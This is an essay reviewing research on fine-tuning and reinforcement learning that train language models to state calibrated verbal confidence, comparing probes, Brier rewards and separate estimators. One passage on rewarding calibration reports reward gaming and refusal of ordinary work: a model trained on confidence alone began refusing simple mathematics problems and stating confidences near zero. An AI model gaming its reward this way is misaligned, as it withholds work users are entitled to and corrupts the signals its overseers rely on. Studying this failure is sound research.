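In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). The entropy of its first-token probabilities separated them better (0.701), and linear probes of its hidden states scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and position.

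Cacioli registered a plan to close this gap by fine-tuning. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of right answers determined the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn mistakes. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, a result that required stopping under the registered rules.

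The filter had left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95%, so the model could fit the data by always stating 95%. Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. This time the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501. On exam questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

The registered failure is more informative about the training data than about readout, because a model can't learn when to state low confidence from examples that hardly ever state it. The rescue is better evidence that training can improve the reports, but Cacioli devised it after seeing the failure and tried it on one model with one random seed. The new reports are also crude. The model stated 5% confidence on about half of the questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% on nearly all the others,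 of which it got 77.1% right. That implies a calibration error of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, so training changed the answers as well as the reports.

Cacioli calls the training target self-consistency and reports that it separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly (0.999). But the target counts right answers, which requires an answer key. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly, but its target is 5%. The model was therefore learning to report how often it is right, not how much its answers vary.

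### From a hidden state to a stated number

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took their training targets from a probe instead. Using trivia questions, they fitted a linear probe to the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer. For the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, the calibration error on new trivia questions was 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. On EntityQuestions, a dataset the probe had not been trained on, the errors were 0.529 and 0.014.

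The team then sampled 20 responses per training question and replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score. They discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The resulting model states its confidence in words, so users don't need access to its hidden states. In a variant, the team gave every answer to a question the average probe score for that question.

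The team compared this method with several others, including *ConfTuner* (2025), which applies a Brier score to the probabilities a model assigns to the possible confidence values. The table gives averages over three sets of factual questions outside the training data.

| Training target | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
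| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Whether the answer was right (*ConfTuner*) | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe score of each answer | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score of the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning on the same responses with their original confidence left the calibration error at 0.522, so the improvement came from the new confidence numbers. The share of right answers estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did, but it was a worse training target. When the researchers reassigned those shares to follow the probe's ranking, the error fell from about 0.23 to 0.145. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report what its hidden state encodes, but can only memorise variation that the state doesn't encode.

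This is some of the best evidence for a failure of readout, but it has limits. *ConfTuner* got a higher AUROC without any probe. A probe's scores also vary more smoothly than counts of right answers, which could make them easier to learn from the questions alone. The fine-tuned model started from the base version of Qwen, but the probe had read the hidden states of the reasoning version. Starting from the reasoning version gave a slightly higher error (0.135), so the method doesn't depend on the exact states the probe read.

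The model learned to report mostly how well it knew the subject of a question. The probe only weakly separated right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC 0.650), and giving all of those answers the same score worked slightly better than scoring each one separately.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions, cutting the calibration error on MMLU-Pro, which was not in the training data, from 0.127 to 0.058. But when the model chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, its confidence was high both before and after training, and so was the probe's score (0.67 on average). Reporting the probe's signal more accurately can't help with these misconceptions, because the signal is wrong.

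### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Developers usually reward only right answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score already makes it best to state the true probability p, and the expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

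With the penalty alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could then score perfectly by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained a model first on accuracy and then on confidence alone. The model began refusing to solve simple mathematics problems and stated confidences such as 0.003.

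Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, their reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other question sets, the calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The model analyzed its uncertainty in writing before stating a number, but when the researchers told it to skip this step, the error on the original task rose only to 0.09.

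When Wang and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell but discrimination, measured by AUROC, did not improve. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model states during training. A model that states 95% in 99 out of 100 attempts rarely states 30%, even when 30% would receive a higher reward. On a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

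Wang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, which fits the lesson of Cacioli's failed experiment. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) identifies another obstacle by proving that, under its assumptions, the updates that raise an overconfident model's accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration.

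### Confidence before the answer

Li and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before answering. The target was the share of correct answers among the model's current attempts at the question, so it changed as the model improved. To prevent refusals, the researchers rewarded the confidence and the answer separately but trained both together. They trained the models only on mathematics problems but also tested them on other subjects. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, including results for a probe and for a separate small model that was given only the question.

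| Source of confidence | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | Factual questions: calibration error | Factual questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's statement | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Separate model, question only | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Probe | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Trained statement before answering | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The trained statements transferred to factual questions better than the probe did. The advantage was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter version, and on mathematics its statements had a lower AUROC than the probe (0.71 compared with 0.84). The separate model nearly matched the probe on mathematics without access to the answering model's hidden states.

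### Words against a separate estimator

Damani and colleagues found that trained confidence statements transferred to new tasks better than a separate classifier did. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Words Fall Short*, after limiting how long they trained the separate network. With Qwen3-8B, the network's AUROC was 0.757 on the training task and 0.724 on other tasks, compared with 0.596 and 0.646 for stated confidence trained with Damani and colleagues' reward. Longer training improved the network's fit to its training data but worsened its Brier score on other tasks from 0.184 to 0.258.

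Xu and colleagues then alternated between training the language model to write reasoning that helped the estimator judge the answer more accurately and retraining the estimator on the new responses. After two rounds, the AUROC was 0.800 on the training task and 0.738 on other tasks.

They conclude that hidden representations contain richer signals than statements do. But the estimator is a second language model that reads the question and the response as text, so it uses its own hidden states, not the first model's. It may be judging independently whether an answer is right. The final score also comes from the estimator, so the method doesn't test how much the first model could learn to put into words.

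### Training on more than one number

All these targets are single numbers, so training on them can improve a model's summary of its uncertainty but doesn't teach it to describe the distribution more fully. Few studies train models to report more than a single number. Kirchhof and colleagues found that fine-tuning on summaries of sampled answers generalised poorly. Arabi and colleagues trained a model to sample from stated distributions, not to describe its own.

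*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* also used reinforcement learning to train models to list possible answers with probabilities that sum to 1. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the calibration error on open questions to 0.093, compared with 0.254 for a model trained to state a single confidence. However, the reward followed Damani and colleagues' formula, which scores only the confidence in the final answer. The probabilities had to sum to 1, but the model had no other incentive to divide the remaining probability correctly among the other answers.

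Puri and colleagues scored every answer their model listed. On questions with missing information, the model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, so their confidences should usually have summed to much less than 1. They tended to sum to 1 anyway, as if those answers covered every possibility. The model's top answer had a calibration error of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer.

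*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training on shape. GPT-OSS-20B predicted how much faster one program would run than another by assigning probabilities to eight ordered ranges. One reward used a Brier score over all eight. Another used the continuous ranked probability score, which also depends on how far the probability lies from the true range. If a model puts 60% on the true range and 40% on another, the Brier penalty is the same wherever the 40% lies, but the ranked penalty is three times as large if it lies three ranges away instead of one. When the right drug dose is 5 mg, a reward of this kind could penalize probability on 50 mg more than probability on 6 mg.

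The Brier reward cut the calibration error from 0.441 to about 0.335. The ranked reward cut it by only 0.025, slightly less than a reward for accuracy alone did. All three rewards increased the average error of the predicted speed. Since the calibration error used only the probability of the top range, these results don't show whether the rest of the distribution became more accurate.

### Better readout or a new skill

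Even when a model reports only a single number, better reports don't prove that training gave it access to a state it already had. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that predicting correctness is a general skill that models learn from records of past answers. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from exam questions alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. A Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models also predicted each model's correctness better than a copy trained on that model's record alone.

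Different models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide any private information a model has about its own correctness. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested probes on questions that one model answered correctly and another did not. On factual questions, probes of a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better than probes of other models' states. On mathematics they had no advantage. Models therefore seem to hold some private information about which facts they can recall, but the study did not test whether they can be trained to report it.

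Training could improve a model's reports by teaching it either to read an existing state or to judge questions by their difficulty. The standard test of privileged access could separate these explanations if it were limited to questions that only one of the two models can answer. If the trained model still predicted its own correctness better than the other model did, that would suggest better readout. Cacioli's shuffled targets can't settle this, because they would prevent a model from learning either skill.

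Another control would be to teach a model new facts after its confidence training, without training its confidence again. If its reports are based on an existing internal state, its confidence should rise on questions about those facts. If it only learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, its confidence should stay low even when it can now answer correctly.
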